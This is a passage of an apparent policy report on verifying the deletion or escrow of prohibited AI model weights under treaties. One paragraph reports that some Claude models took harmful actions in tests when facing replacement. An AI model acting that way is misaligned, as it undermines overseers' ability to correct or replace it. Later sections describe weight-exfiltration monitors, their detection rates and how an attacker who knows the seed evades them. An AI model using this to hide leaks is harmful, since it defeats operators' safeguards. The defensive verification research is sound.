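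Hardware controls of this kind would not stop a state that kept a finished model's weights from running them. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100-class accelerators unmonitored, partly to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s have 16 × 80 GB = 1,280 GB of memory, enough to hold the one-terabyte example model.

Miotti and Wasil (2023) go further in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Article II of their draft requires states to ban the development, possession, use and transfer of systems above 10²⁴ operations, so keeping the weights would itself be a violation. But the main articles contain no procedure for surrendering or destroying them. The closest provision is a duty to prepare emergency plans, such as withdrawing online access to a dangerous model, which leaves the weights with the developer. The ban might also hinder escrow, because handing weights to a custodian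 is a transfer and storing them is possession, so the treaty would need an exception.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would allow training above a compute threshold under strict oversight, with audits of the developer's models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Individual states would be ultimately responsible for enforcing the pause, according to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a forum post about the proposal. The developer would normally still have the weights during a pause, as with the models that companies withheld in 2026, and the government enforcing the pause might itself want to use them.

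### Four places to keep a prohibited model

A state that deposits model weights in a foreign vault may still have a copy, unlike a state that deposits plutonium. Every design below therefore secures only the copy that the prover has surrendered, and is of little use if the prover has hidden another. The designs differ in who could take the surrendered copy and in what would happen to it if the agreement collapsed.

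| Design | Who could take the model | If the agreement collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage on the prover's soil | The prover, by breaking the seals | The prover has the model back within minutes |
| Storage in a third state | The host; anyone who can hack, bribe or threaten it | The host decides who gets it |
| Storage by an international body | Staff working secretly for a government; the country where the vault stands | The members may disagree about who inherits it |
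| Encrypted weights, with the key split between states | Enough key holders acting together | Holders can destroy their parts of the key |

Sealed storage in the prover's own country is the least disruptive option for the prover. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests confining weights to the data centre that trained them, so that a monitoring party would know where all use of the model takes place. The security would have to withstand insiders working for the host country, so the host would probably have to build it together with its rivals. The paper estimates that this would take one to five years.

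*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) includes a usable component, the "weight enclave", which is an isolated group of machines in a single building that runs only authorised software and limits how fast data can leave. The standard prohibits direct network connections between enclaves in different buildings and requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted drives. If the limit were 100 kilobits per second, a figure chosen here for illustration, the example model would take two and a half years to leak out.

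However, the standard is meant to protect the owner from theft, and here the suspect is the prover, which owns the weights. Inspectors could add seals and cameras, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites. These would reveal that the prover had opened the store but would not prevent it from doing so. The prover could copy the weights onto a portable drive before anyone responded.

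Storing the weights in a third state keeps the file outside the prover's territory. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a similar arrangement for chips, in which the United States would house many of them in a jurisdiction it has little control over and continue to use them remotely. Scher and colleagues also mention moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a party left the agreement. This is a strong guarantee for chips, because the owner no longer has them.

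A host that holds weights also acquires a model it may be unable to train itself, and it can copy the file as easily as the prover could. A small host might give in to pressure from a powerful ally. Encrypting the weights removes much of the temptation, but requires someone other than the host to hold the key.

*Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a country with powerful AI might steal its resources back from escrow. A prover that had hidden a copy of its model would not need to steal it back, but could use the copy to break into the vault and steal other states' models. The escrow holder might be able to respond by destroying what it holds. That would keep the thief from taking chips still in the building, but it would not affect weights the thief had already copied.

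An international body would be less exposed to pressure from one government. President Eisenhower suggested a nuclear version of the idea in 1953, an international "nuclear bank" with custody of fissile material, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites as similar to one of its own proposals. But the effectiveness of international custody would depend on the body's voting rules. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the council initially consists of the United States and China. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto decisions of the technical body. If that body held a model surrendered by one of the two, that government could block an order to destroy it.

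An alternative version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It proposes an agency with a 15-member council that makes most decisions by majority vote. One state couldn't block a model's destruction under this system, but a majority could also vote to release the model to somebody the prover fears.

The two versions also treat secrets differently. The agency would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. In the US–China version, the technical body would have to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both governments. Read literally, that requirement could cover checkpoints, although Article XIII says that parties will not gain access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. No government is likely to deposit a frontier model until the drafters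 settle which rule takes priority.

Some proposals would have an international body train the most powerful models itself. Scholefield and colleagues review several, including a Joint AI Safety Laboratory for models above 10²³ operations and a Multinational AGI Consortium for those above 10²⁴. The weights would be in international custody from the start, so no member state would have a private copy unless an employee stole one. This approach doesn't help with models that a state has already trained alone.

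### Splitting a key between states

A custodian can hold the decryption key instead of the weights themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body, such as a treaty organisation, releases the key only after assessing the model. The developer could still misuse the model internally, so the proposal combines locking with other controls, such as limits on training.

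If one organisation holds the whole key, one corrupt official may be enough to release it. Secret sharing avoids this by splitting the key into shares, so that an agreed number of holders must combine theirs to rebuild it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Say the secret is 13. Somebody picks a random slope, here 5, and draws the line

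y = 13 + 5x (modulo 17)

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Three states receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3:

State A: 13 + 5 = 18, which leaves 1
State B: 13 + 10 = 23, which leaves 6
State C: 13 + 15 = 28, which leaves 11

Any two of them can recover the secret. States A and B find that the line rises by 6 − 1 = 5 per step. One step back from A's share is 1 − 5 = −4, which is the same as 13 modulo 17. States A and C find a rise of 10 over two steps, which gives the same slope and the same secret. States B and C find a rise of 5, go back two steps from 6, and also get −4.

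One state alone learns nothing about the secret. State A knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 1, modulo 17. A secret of 0 would mean a slope of 1, and a secret of 2 would mean a slope of 16. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely, so State A's share makes no secret more likely than it was before. More computing power doesn't change this. Real systems replace 17 with a prime number large enough for a 256-bit key. To require three holders instead of two, they replace the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

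### Why the states have to generate the key together

Whoever draws the line knows that the secret is 13. If the prover draws it and hands out the shares, it can keep the secret and decrypt the model at any time. If the verifier draws it, the verifier can decrypt any copy of the file that its spies obtain. Nobody can tell from the shares whether whoever made them kept the secret.

The states can avoid this by each drawing a line and adding the lines together:

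State A: 4 + 2x
State B: 7 + 9x
State C: 2 + 11x
Sum: 13 + 22x, which is 13 + 5x modulo 17

Each state tells every other state only the height of its line at the recipient's position. State A, at x = 1, has 6 from its own line and receives 16 from B and 13 from C. These add up to 35, which leaves a remainder of 1, the same share as before. No state has seen the combined line or the secret number, which is also 13. A cheating state could try to choose its line after learning about the others, or send heights that don't lie on one line. Cryptographers prevent this by having each state lodge commitments in advance and checking the heights against them.

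A machine still has to encrypt the weights with a key that nobody knows. Public-key encryption makes this possible, because the states can publish a second number, derived from the shared secret, that encrypts files but can't decrypt them. The machine would choose an ordinary key, encrypt the terabyte of weights with it, encrypt that short key with the published number, and erase its own copy of the key. To decrypt the file later, each holder can separately compute a partial result from its share, so the whole secret never has to exist in one place.

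During encryption, though, the machine has both the ordinary key and the unencrypted weights, so it has to be one that both sides trust, such as the vetted cluster proposed for testing surrendered files.

### How many holders it should take

If fewer holders are needed to open the file, theft becomes easier. If more are needed, accidental loss does. Take three holders, each with a 10% chance of leaking its share during the life of the treaty. The chance that a thief can decrypt the model is

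any two of three needed: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%
all three needed: 0.1³ = 0.1%

If each of three holders independently has a 10% chance of losing its share, the model becomes unreadable in 2.8% of cases when any two shares are enough to recover it, and in 27% of cases when all three are needed. A company storing its only copy of a product would find a 27% risk unacceptable, but the risk is tolerable under a treaty meant to remove the model.

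The calculation assumes that the holders fail independently, but governments often don't. If two of the three holders are close allies, a rule that lets any two open the file lets them obtain the model without the third. Under the same rule, a prover that holds one of the shares needs only one other holder to cooperate.

For a suspicious verifier, the best rule is to require every share for decryption and to hold one itself. It can then make all the encrypted copies unreadable by destroying its share, even if the other holders keep theirs or the prover has secretly copied its own. The prover has the same protection, because the verifier can't open the file without the prover's share. If the agreement collapses, either side can make the copies unreadable in seconds by erasing its 32-byte share, whereas sealed vaults give neither side a comparable option.

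But the prover may want the opposite terms. A government that expects its rivals to break the treaty would like a guarantee that it can get its model back. If escrow provides one, the government has less reason to hide a copy as insurance. As an invented example, suppose the guarantee lowers the chance of a hidden copy from 80% to 60%. The verifier's odds that there is none would rise from 1:4 to 2:3, a much larger gain than a perfect wipe would give. The guarantee wouldn't matter to a state that wants to use the model secretly, but it could have a large effect on one that is only nervous about its rivals.

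The drawback of escrow is that a state can recover a powerful model by bringing down the agreement. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises the related objection that escrow may not send a credible signal if it returns resources on a fixed schedule or at a given stage of AI development. The parties have to decide whether they worry more about a hidden copy now or a race to reclaim the deposits later.

### Checking that the custodian still has the file

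Whatever terms they choose, the parties will want to know that the custodian hasn't lost, damaged or replaced the file. They could send inspectors to hash the whole terabyte, but a proof of retrievability takes less work. In this protocol, the holder of a file shows, without sending it, that it can still be recovered in full.

In one version, before the deposit, the parties encrypt the file and cut it into about 244 million blocks of 4 KB each. They hash every block, then hash the results in pairs, repeating the pairing for 28 rounds until a single hash remains. Every party keeps that 32-byte hash.

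To check on the custodian, a party names a block at random. The custodian returns the block and the 28 neighbouring hashes (less than 1 KB) needed to recompute the final hash. If the result matches, the block is genuine. A custodian that has lost 1% of the blocks has a 99% chance of failing at least one of 460 such challenges. To cover smaller losses, the parties add enough redundant data before the deposit to reconstruct a missing 1% of the file from the rest. The blocks are encrypted, so they reveal nothing about the model.

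In the proof of secure erasure described earlier, the verifier also requests random blocks, but that proof works because a machine's memory is limited. The number of copies of a file has no such limit. A prover with ten hidden copies is exactly as likely to pass a proof of retrievability as a prover with none.

Proofs of retrievability can support a promise to preserve a model, but not a promise to delete one. They don't establish where the copy is, because a custodian that had lost the file could fetch each requested block from the prover's hidden copy unless the time limit was very tight. Any file registered at the start can also pass, even a terabyte of random data, so the parties have to establish the model's identity before encrypting it.

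### Keeping or destroying the surrendered copy

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Some of its reasons were practical: users become attached to particular models, researchers may want to study old ones, and some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement.

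Anthropic also gave a reason it called more speculative: models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, and retirement might affect them. If so, deleting a prohibited model could wrong it. Nobody knows how likely this is. An encrypted file in a foreign vault would preserve the model as well as the developer could, but the concern counts against any key arrangement that lets one government make the file permanently unreadable. A promise to preserve old models also complicates verification, because an honest company with an archive looks much like one that is cheating by hiding a copy. Inspectors would need the archive to be declared and sealed.

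A treaty body would have other reasons to keep a prohibited model. The model is evidence of the violation, and if a suspicious AI service appeared years later, investigators could compare the two. A hash would not be enough for this, because rounding the weights or retraining them slightly changes the hash. The custodian could instead record the model's answers to several thousand secret prompts and then destroy the weights. The record would be a few megabytes, and nobody could run the model from it. It would be less reliable for identifying a heavily retrained copy, and investigators would want to compare the weights themselves in that case.

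Safety researchers might use the model to learn how a dangerous ability arises during training, or to test ways of detecting it. Cyber defenders could use a model that is good at hacking to find weaknesses before an enemy does, as Anthropic allowed selected organisations to do with Mythos Preview. Both uses require running the model. The custodian would have to decrypt it onto at least six accelerators and admit a changing group of specialists, any of whom might steal it. Every member state would have a defensive use to propose, and the prohibited model could soon be in regular use for purposes described as defensive. Smaller models might be enough for much of the research.

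The risk of theft is the most obvious argument for destroying the weights. If weights in a well-guarded vault have a 1% chance of being stolen in any year, the chance over 20 years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Splitting the key lowers this risk, but only while the model stays encrypted. In a crisis, a government that has kept its promise for years may also decide that it needs the most capable model available.

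Whether to destroy the escrowed copy depends largely on whether the prover has cheated. If the prover was honest, the escrowed copy is the last one, and destroying it eliminates the risk of theft. If the prover has a hidden copy, destroying the escrowed one leaves the prover as the only state with the model and prevents everyone else from studying it. The verifier doesn't know which is true, but if it thinks cheating is four times as likely as honesty, it has a good reason to keep the copy. An honest prover would then see a rival insisting on keeping the prover's best model, and might suspect that disarmament was never the aim.

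The case for destroying the weights grows stronger over time. They are most useful as evidence in the first months, while the parties are still arguing about what the model is and where it came from, and defenders could do their most urgent work in the same period. After that, the risk of theft keeps accumulating, while the benefit of keeping the weights shrinks as permitted models and defences improve. A sensible rule would be to encrypt the model under a key that needs every holder's share, keep it for a fixed period such as two years, and have the holders destroy their shares at the end unless all of them agree to an extension. A single holder that destroys its share makes the deposit unreadable, even if the others break their word and keep theirs.

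## Ruling out a hidden copy

Wiping, key destruction and escrow deal with copies the prover admits to having. To believe there are no others, a verifier needs evidence that would probably have looked different if the prover had kept a hidden copy.

### What a successful wipe shows

Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 30% chance that the prover has a hidden copy. This is lower than the four-to-one odds used so far, and might suit a state with a fairly good record. The prover successfully wipes every declared machine in front of inspectors. A careful cheat would pass this test as easily as an honest prover, so by Bayes' rule the probability stays at 30%. Out of 100 such provers, all 100 would pass and 30 would still have hidden copies.

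Now suppose inspectors also have a record of everything that left the site from the first day of training, and that it would have exposed 90% of attempts to take the weights out. Of the 30 cheats, the record exposes 27. The other three have clean records, as do the 70 honest provers, so the chance that a prover with a clean record has a hidden copy is

3 / (3 + 70) = 4.1%

The same record is less reassuring to a verifier whose suspicion starts at 80%. That suspicion falls to 8 / (8 + 20), or 29%, about where the less suspicious verifier started. To lower it to 4%, the record would have to expose nearly 99% of attempts.

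A good record may also deter cheating. Cankaya points out that a state that wants to keep its cheating secret has to succeed every time, and has no reason to try if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If the chance of detection is 90%, the penalty only has to be about 11% larger than the gain. But if a government thinks a model could decide a war, perhaps no penalty is large enough to deter it.

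False alarms weaken the record. If technical faults made half of the honest provers look suspicious, alarms would come from 27 cheats and 35 honest provers, so an alarm would more likely be wrong than right. Cankaya notes that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a stray cosmic ray. He recommends testing the system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms, and agreeing on how to investigate an alarm and reach a finding of either error or malice.

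### Recording all traffic from the start of training

The record begins with a perimeter around the hardware that holds the weights. During training, the weights are in the accelerators' memory and the checkpoints go to nearby storage, so the perimeter has to enclose both, and possibly the whole cluster. All data entering or leaving the perimeter then has to pass through a few monitored cables.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for those cables that handles outgoing data in four steps.

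1. It removes hidden signals from the packets in which data travels. Each packet has a header with addresses and reference numbers, and a sender can choose some of these freely, so they could carry a secret message. The gateway overwrites them with random numbers. The prover and the verifier each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
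2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the prover can't signal through their timing.
3. A network tap on the cable computes hashes of the packets' contents.
4. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier, and the prover keeps the data. An optical splitter, made of glass fibres fused together, gives the prover a copy of what the verifier receives, so that it can check that no secrets are leaving.

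Months later, the verifier can pick some of the hashes and demand the data behind them. The prover loads the data into a sealed group of computers at the site, which includes machines from each side. These machines check the data against the hashes and re-run the declared work to see whether it produces that traffic. They release a result only if they agree, so neither side has to trust the other's chips.

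If the prover had sent a terabyte of weights through the cable, it would have to explain the extra traffic, and it might claim that an encrypted file was a customer's backup. Cankaya and colleagues therefore place the gateway where the traffic is unencrypted, or require the prover to keep the keys so that the sealed computers can decrypt the traffic later.

The verifier needs to check only a small sample. Suppose the example facility's 10,000 accelerators are serving customers at full load. Cankaya and colleagues assume 2,000 tokens per second for each accelerator and about 200 bytes of packaging per token, which comes to 4 GB per second, or 346 TB a day. A terabyte of disguised weights would make up 0.29% of one day's traffic, and checking 3,000 random pieces of that traffic would have a 99.98% chance of finding some of it. Spreading the export over 100 days wouldn't help the cheater if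 the verifier checked 3,000 pieces every day, because the total number of checks would rise 100-fold as the share of weights in the traffic fell 100-fold.

The verifier can also re-examine old traffic with better software, as long as the prover is required to keep the data. A cheating prover would therefore have to disguise the weights well enough to evade future detection methods too.

Nobody has built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handles about 39 megabits per second, far below the 100 gigabits per second of a typical data-centre link, though other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

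The record also has to cover every transfer of the model. A developer usually copies a finished model to other data centres for customers to use. Each of those sites needs its own perimeter and taps, because a single unmonitored site leaves a gap in the record. The hashes at the receiving end also have to match those at the sending end.

### Limits on outgoing data

Taps reveal an export afterwards, and a speed limit gives inspectors time to stop it. A slow link greatly delays the transfer of a terabyte of weights but hardly delays that of a 256-bit encryption key.

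| Speed of the route out | 1 TB of weights | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Instantly |
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | Instantly |
| 1 kilobit per second | About 250 years | A quarter of a second |
| 1 kilobit per day | About 22 million years | 6 hours |

The lowest speed is roughly what Cankaya and colleagues estimate for a cluster of 200,000 accelerators in which the prover fakes hardware failures and signals through the moment each answer breaks off. That is too slow to move weights, but a prover that has already taken out an encrypted copy, perhaps in an approved backup, only needs to get the key out. An encrypted backup of the weights therefore has to count as a copy, even if the key has never left the building.

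A limit of 1 MB per second would barely hinder a site that only trains models, because such a site has few reasons to send data out, but it would severely disrupt a site that serves customers. Each token carries at most about 17 bits of information, so the example facility's answers alone could take up 43 MB per second, even without packaging. At that speed, a terabyte could leave the site in six and a half hours, so inspectors there have to rely on checking what the traffic contains.

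### People, drives and stray signals

The gateway is useless if somebody can walk out with the weights. Memory cards the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB. Inspectors would have to search everybody who leaves, block unused ports on the servers, and keep anything that can store data inside, including broken drives and discarded servers. Cankaya's design calls for continuous monitoring of who enters, what equipment they touch, the taps' wiring and the outside of the building. It also calls for random inspections of the parts that control the flow of data.

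A server can also send data without a network cable, for instance by varying its radio emissions or the current in its power line. Cankaya considers these the fastest such routes, and recommends filters on the power lines and transmitters that drown out the radio signals. He thinks limiting these routes to less than a few kilobits per second is much more achievable than blocking them completely. That limit would protect weights but not keys, which are far smaller.

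Physical security is probably the weakest part of the record, and Cankaya and colleagues assume it rather than try to solve it. It also limits the value of the other checks, because a cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If the taps would expose 99% of exports but searches would find only 60% of smuggled memory cards, the cheat will use a memory card. A clean record then lowers a 30% suspicion to 12 / (12 + 70), or about 15%. If searches also caught 99%, it would fall to about 0.4%.

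### Leaks through the model's answers

A site that serves customers has to send out answers, and whoever controls the servers could hide data in the wording of those answers. Researchers have studied how to detect this to protect AI companies from theft.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, rerun a prompt on a trusted server with the same random seed, as in the replay tests for a surrendered file. Their detector flags differences that rounding is unlikely to explain. They tested it on four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it cut the amount of data an attacker could hide to below 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, while wrongly flagging about 0.01% of tokens. They estimate that this would lengthen a 1 TB leak from about a day to more than 200 days.

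That estimate assumes modest traffic. Cankaya and colleagues applied the same result, about 0.1 bits per token, to a cluster of 200,000 accelerators at full load. They calculated a leak rate of 40 megabits per second, enough to leak 1 TB in under three days. At the example facility, which is a twentieth of that size, the same leak would take about 46 days. Both times assume the worst case, in which the cheat controls every answer.

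Rinberg and colleagues point out that a stolen model may no longer be valuable after months or years of slow leakage. It would keep its value for longer under a treaty that has halted the development of better models.

Checking each word separately also wastes evidence, because a patient cheat can stay just below the level that triggers an alarm. Honest servers are noisy too. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model. They therefore combine weak evidence from many answers in a running score. It starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

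1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer is suspicious, meaning it contains a mismatch that rounding would seldom cause, and 0 otherwise. The number q is an upper estimate of how often an honest server gives suspicious answers, and λ sets how much each answer changes the score. With q = 10% and λ = 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one by 0.8. On an honest server the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not tend to rise. If 40% of answers are suspicious, the score typically passes 200 after about 19 answers.

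The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. The chance that an honest server ever reaches that score is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts, which matters because a treaty might need the monitor to run for years. Adding the same allowance for an error in q gives a total false-alarm risk of 1%. These limits hold only if the prompts and software stay similar to those used to estimate q.

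The monitor detected every simulated leak by an attacker who didn't know the random seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. It was much less reliable against an attacker who knew the seed, as a prover that runs its own servers normally would. On one of the four models, it missed every such leak over 250 answers, at rates of up to about 0.03 bits per token. At the highest of these rates, the example facility could leak 1 TB in about five months.

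The best remedy is to make the model's answers exactly repeatable, so that any difference is suspicious. Cankaya thinks this is possible without a serious slowdown if the operator logs details such as how many requests the chips processed together. Until operators do this, a verifier could insist that a site holding a suspect model stop serving customers while the parties decide what to do with the model.

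### When the run was covert

A covert run has no such record, because the prover trained the model on unmonitored machines. Copies could have left the site at any time before inspectors found it. The verifier also has reason to start with a probability above 30% that a hidden copy exists, because the prover has already hidden an entire training run.

Most physical evidence helps detect computing runs rather than stored copies of the weights. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that don't need the suspected state's permission, including infrared satellite images, electricity data, customs records and financial records. These may reveal an undeclared data centre, and its electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing took place there. But a drive stored in a safe gives off no heat and uses no electricity, so to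 find copies, the verifier depends mainly on the site's logs and the people who worked there.

Seized logs may show which checkpoints the training software saved, which machines read them, and where the backups went. A logged transfer to an undeclared building is strong evidence of a hidden copy, because the prover had no reason to invent it. The prover could also have edited the logs, so finding no such transfer is only weak evidence that no copy exists. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs among the ways to evade inspections. Surprise inspections help, such as the short-notice ones that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

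Inspectors can compare the site's logs with records that the prover may not control, such as a supplier's list of drives sold. Suppose the supplier delivered 400 drives of 4 TB and the inspectors find 396. The missing four could hold 16 copies of the example model. They could also have failed and been thrown away, which an honest operator may be unable to prove, much as Iraq could not account for all its old weapons.

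Baker and colleagues note that employees, unlike whistleblowers, may reveal a violation unintentionally when interviewed. Inspectors could question engineers separately about how many checkpoints they kept, where the backups were, and who could log in. Contradictory answers would show inspectors where to search, but consistent answers could be honest or coached. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's staff, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Baker and colleagues suggest keeping questions within an agreed scope to protect secrets. Questions about storage would suit such a scope because the answers reveal little about how the model works.

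A whistleblower can provide direct evidence, such as the address where a copy is kept. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. A government hiding a model could try to stop its staff from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds guarantees of asylum and reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance. Scher and colleagues consider paying informants, but warn that governments may see this as paying citizens to betray their country.

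How much silence proves depends on how many people would have to know about the copy. As an illustration, say each of them has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is

with 30 people: 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%
with 3 people: 1 − 0.95³ = 14%

A large training run needs many engineers, technicians and suppliers, but three people may be enough to hide a drive. If a verifier starts out 80% sure that there was a secret training run and nobody comes forward, its suspicion falls to 46%. For a hidden drive, it falls only to 77%.

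Intelligence agencies can look for a hidden copy without the prover's cooperation. They might intercept a message about it, recruit somebody who knows where it is, or break into the computer that holds it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests looking for payments for chip rental and running sting operations, such as a false offer of unmonitored chips that might attract somebody with a prohibited model to run. But a government often can't show its evidence without exposing the source, so other states may not believe it. Baker and colleagues expect states with weak intelligence services to rely on states with stronger ones. That would be awkward if the stronger state was also the prover's main rival.

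These methods can show that a hidden copy exists, sometimes conclusively, but they provide only weak evidence that none does. They are more likely to detect a copy once the prover starts using it, because the prover then needs chips, electricity and more people.

### Controlling use instead of possession

If the verifier can't rule out a hidden copy, it can try to prevent the prover from running one. Weights are useless without hardware to run them, and serving a whole economy or army with a large model takes thousands of accelerators, which are much harder to hide than a file.

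This works only if the verifier knows about the accelerators and what they are doing. The network taps described above would help, because the prover has to show that declared work explains the traffic at each monitored site. Cankaya argues that a system able to detect a permitted model being run for a forbidden purpose, the hardest violation he considers, could also detect a prohibited model.

Another option is to measure the electric current that a chip draws, which doesn't require access to the operator's data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports an experiment on one Nvidia H200 accelerator. Kimpson clamped a sensor around its power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answering prompts or training a small model with 168 million parameters. He then fitted a detector only to recordings of the permitted work,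 in this case idling and answering prompts. The detector flags anything that looks different, so the verifier doesn't have to predict how the operator might cheat.

Kimpson tried five ways of disguising training, such as alternating it with permitted work or running both side by side. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 training episodes hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

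The detector depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left the idle state out of the recordings, the detector raised false alarms during 99.97% of idle time, which inspectors would at least notice. When he mixed some training into the recordings, as a dishonest operator might, the detector could miss hidden training without raising any false alarms. He recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and regularly test the detector with known violations that resemble permitted work.

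A hidden copy would mainly be used to answer prompts, and Kimpson didn't test whether the detector flags an operator swapping one model for another. It is encouraging that the detector flagged all prompt reading when the recordings didn't include that stage of a model's work. But two models of similar size and design may draw very similar currents.

An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, not that it involved a prohibited model. If every accelerator in the example facility gave one false alarm per 8.8 hours, inspectors would have about 27,000 a day to investigate. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, but a large site would need a much lower rate or an automatic way to check alarms against the recorded traffic.

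### Small groups of accelerators

Monitoring large sites doesn't prevent small-scale use of a hidden copy. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, exempts groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents. H100-equivalents normally measure computing speed, but whether a model fits on a group of chips depends on their memory, and newer chips have more of it.

| Nvidia accelerator | Memory per chip | Chips needed to hold 1 TB | Approximate H100-equivalents |
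|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 13 | 13 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 8 | 8 |
| B200 | 180 to 192 GB | 6 | 14 |

The B200 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as the H100. Running the model also takes some working memory, so a seventh B200 would be useful, and seven B200s come almost exactly to the limit. Eight H200s, which fit in one standard server, reach only half the limit. If the prover rounds the weights to 4 bits, four H200s are enough to run the model.

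Seven B200s would produce 14,000 tokens per second at the rate Cankaya and colleagues assume, which is 2,000 per accelerator. A trillion-parameter model with little spare memory would probably be much slower, but even a tenth of that speed would keep 28 AI agents working around the clock at 50 tokens per second each. That may be enough to matter if the treaty banned the model for its hacking ability, though it is far short of a national workforce.

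The prover could also run many such groups. A limit of 16 makes covert training difficult, because the groups would have to exchange large amounts of data to train one model together. But they don't need to communicate to answer prompts, so a hundred separate groups could each run their own copy while staying below the limit.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that controlling the use of a model may be feasible, though very difficult, if the model needs more than 64 leading chips, and is probably infeasible if it runs on consumer hardware. The example model falls between the two, needing between 6 and 13 data-centre chips. The drafters could extend monitoring to any group with more than 500 GB of accelerator memory, which would also cover a 4-bit copy. That would subject many universities and small companies to inspection, and a prover could still run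 the model slowly in the ordinary memory of a large server.

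## Rebuilding a model after its deletion

A prover that has destroyed every copy of the final weights, including hidden ones, may still have earlier checkpoints, the training data, the code and experienced staff. With these, it could train the model again. How long that would take depends on which of these it has kept and how quickly training gets cheaper.

### Repeating the run

Say the prohibited run took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 accelerator can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of that. On 100,000 H100s, a repeat would take

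5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days

The repeat would cost between $530 million and $1.05 billion at rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the range assumed in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

Developing the model the first time would have cost far more than rebuilding it. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the cost of the final training runs for their released models. The final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, a competitor of Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, generating data, unreleased models and other research. A prover that deletes a model still knows the results of its experiments, so it can go straight to the final run. The saving is smaller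 than these percentages imply, because some of the research had nothing to do with that model.

Losing the code and logs would probably delay an experienced team by months rather than years. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a small academic team that, with only limited public information, came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The people who built the original would presumably be quicker.

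### Checkpoints and the base model

If a checkpoint survives, the prover doesn't have to repeat the computing that produced it. With the checkpoint from day 100 of the 146-day training run, the prover needs 46 more days of training to rebuild the model.

Keeping the base model usually saves much more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates, without giving evidence, that for most recent models the later training took less than 10% as much computing as the base model. At 10%, a prover that has kept the base model can finish rebuilding in about 13 days. The 10% figure is probably too low for the newest models, because developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning. It also uses chips less efficiently, so the same number of operations takes longer.

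### Text and smaller models left behind

A prover that has kept text written by the deleted model can also use it to help train a replacement. In distillation, developers have a strong model, the teacher, answer many questions, preferably writing out its reasoning. They then train another model, the student, to predict those answers word by word. The student gets worked solutions to problems that the teacher had to learn to solve by trial and error.

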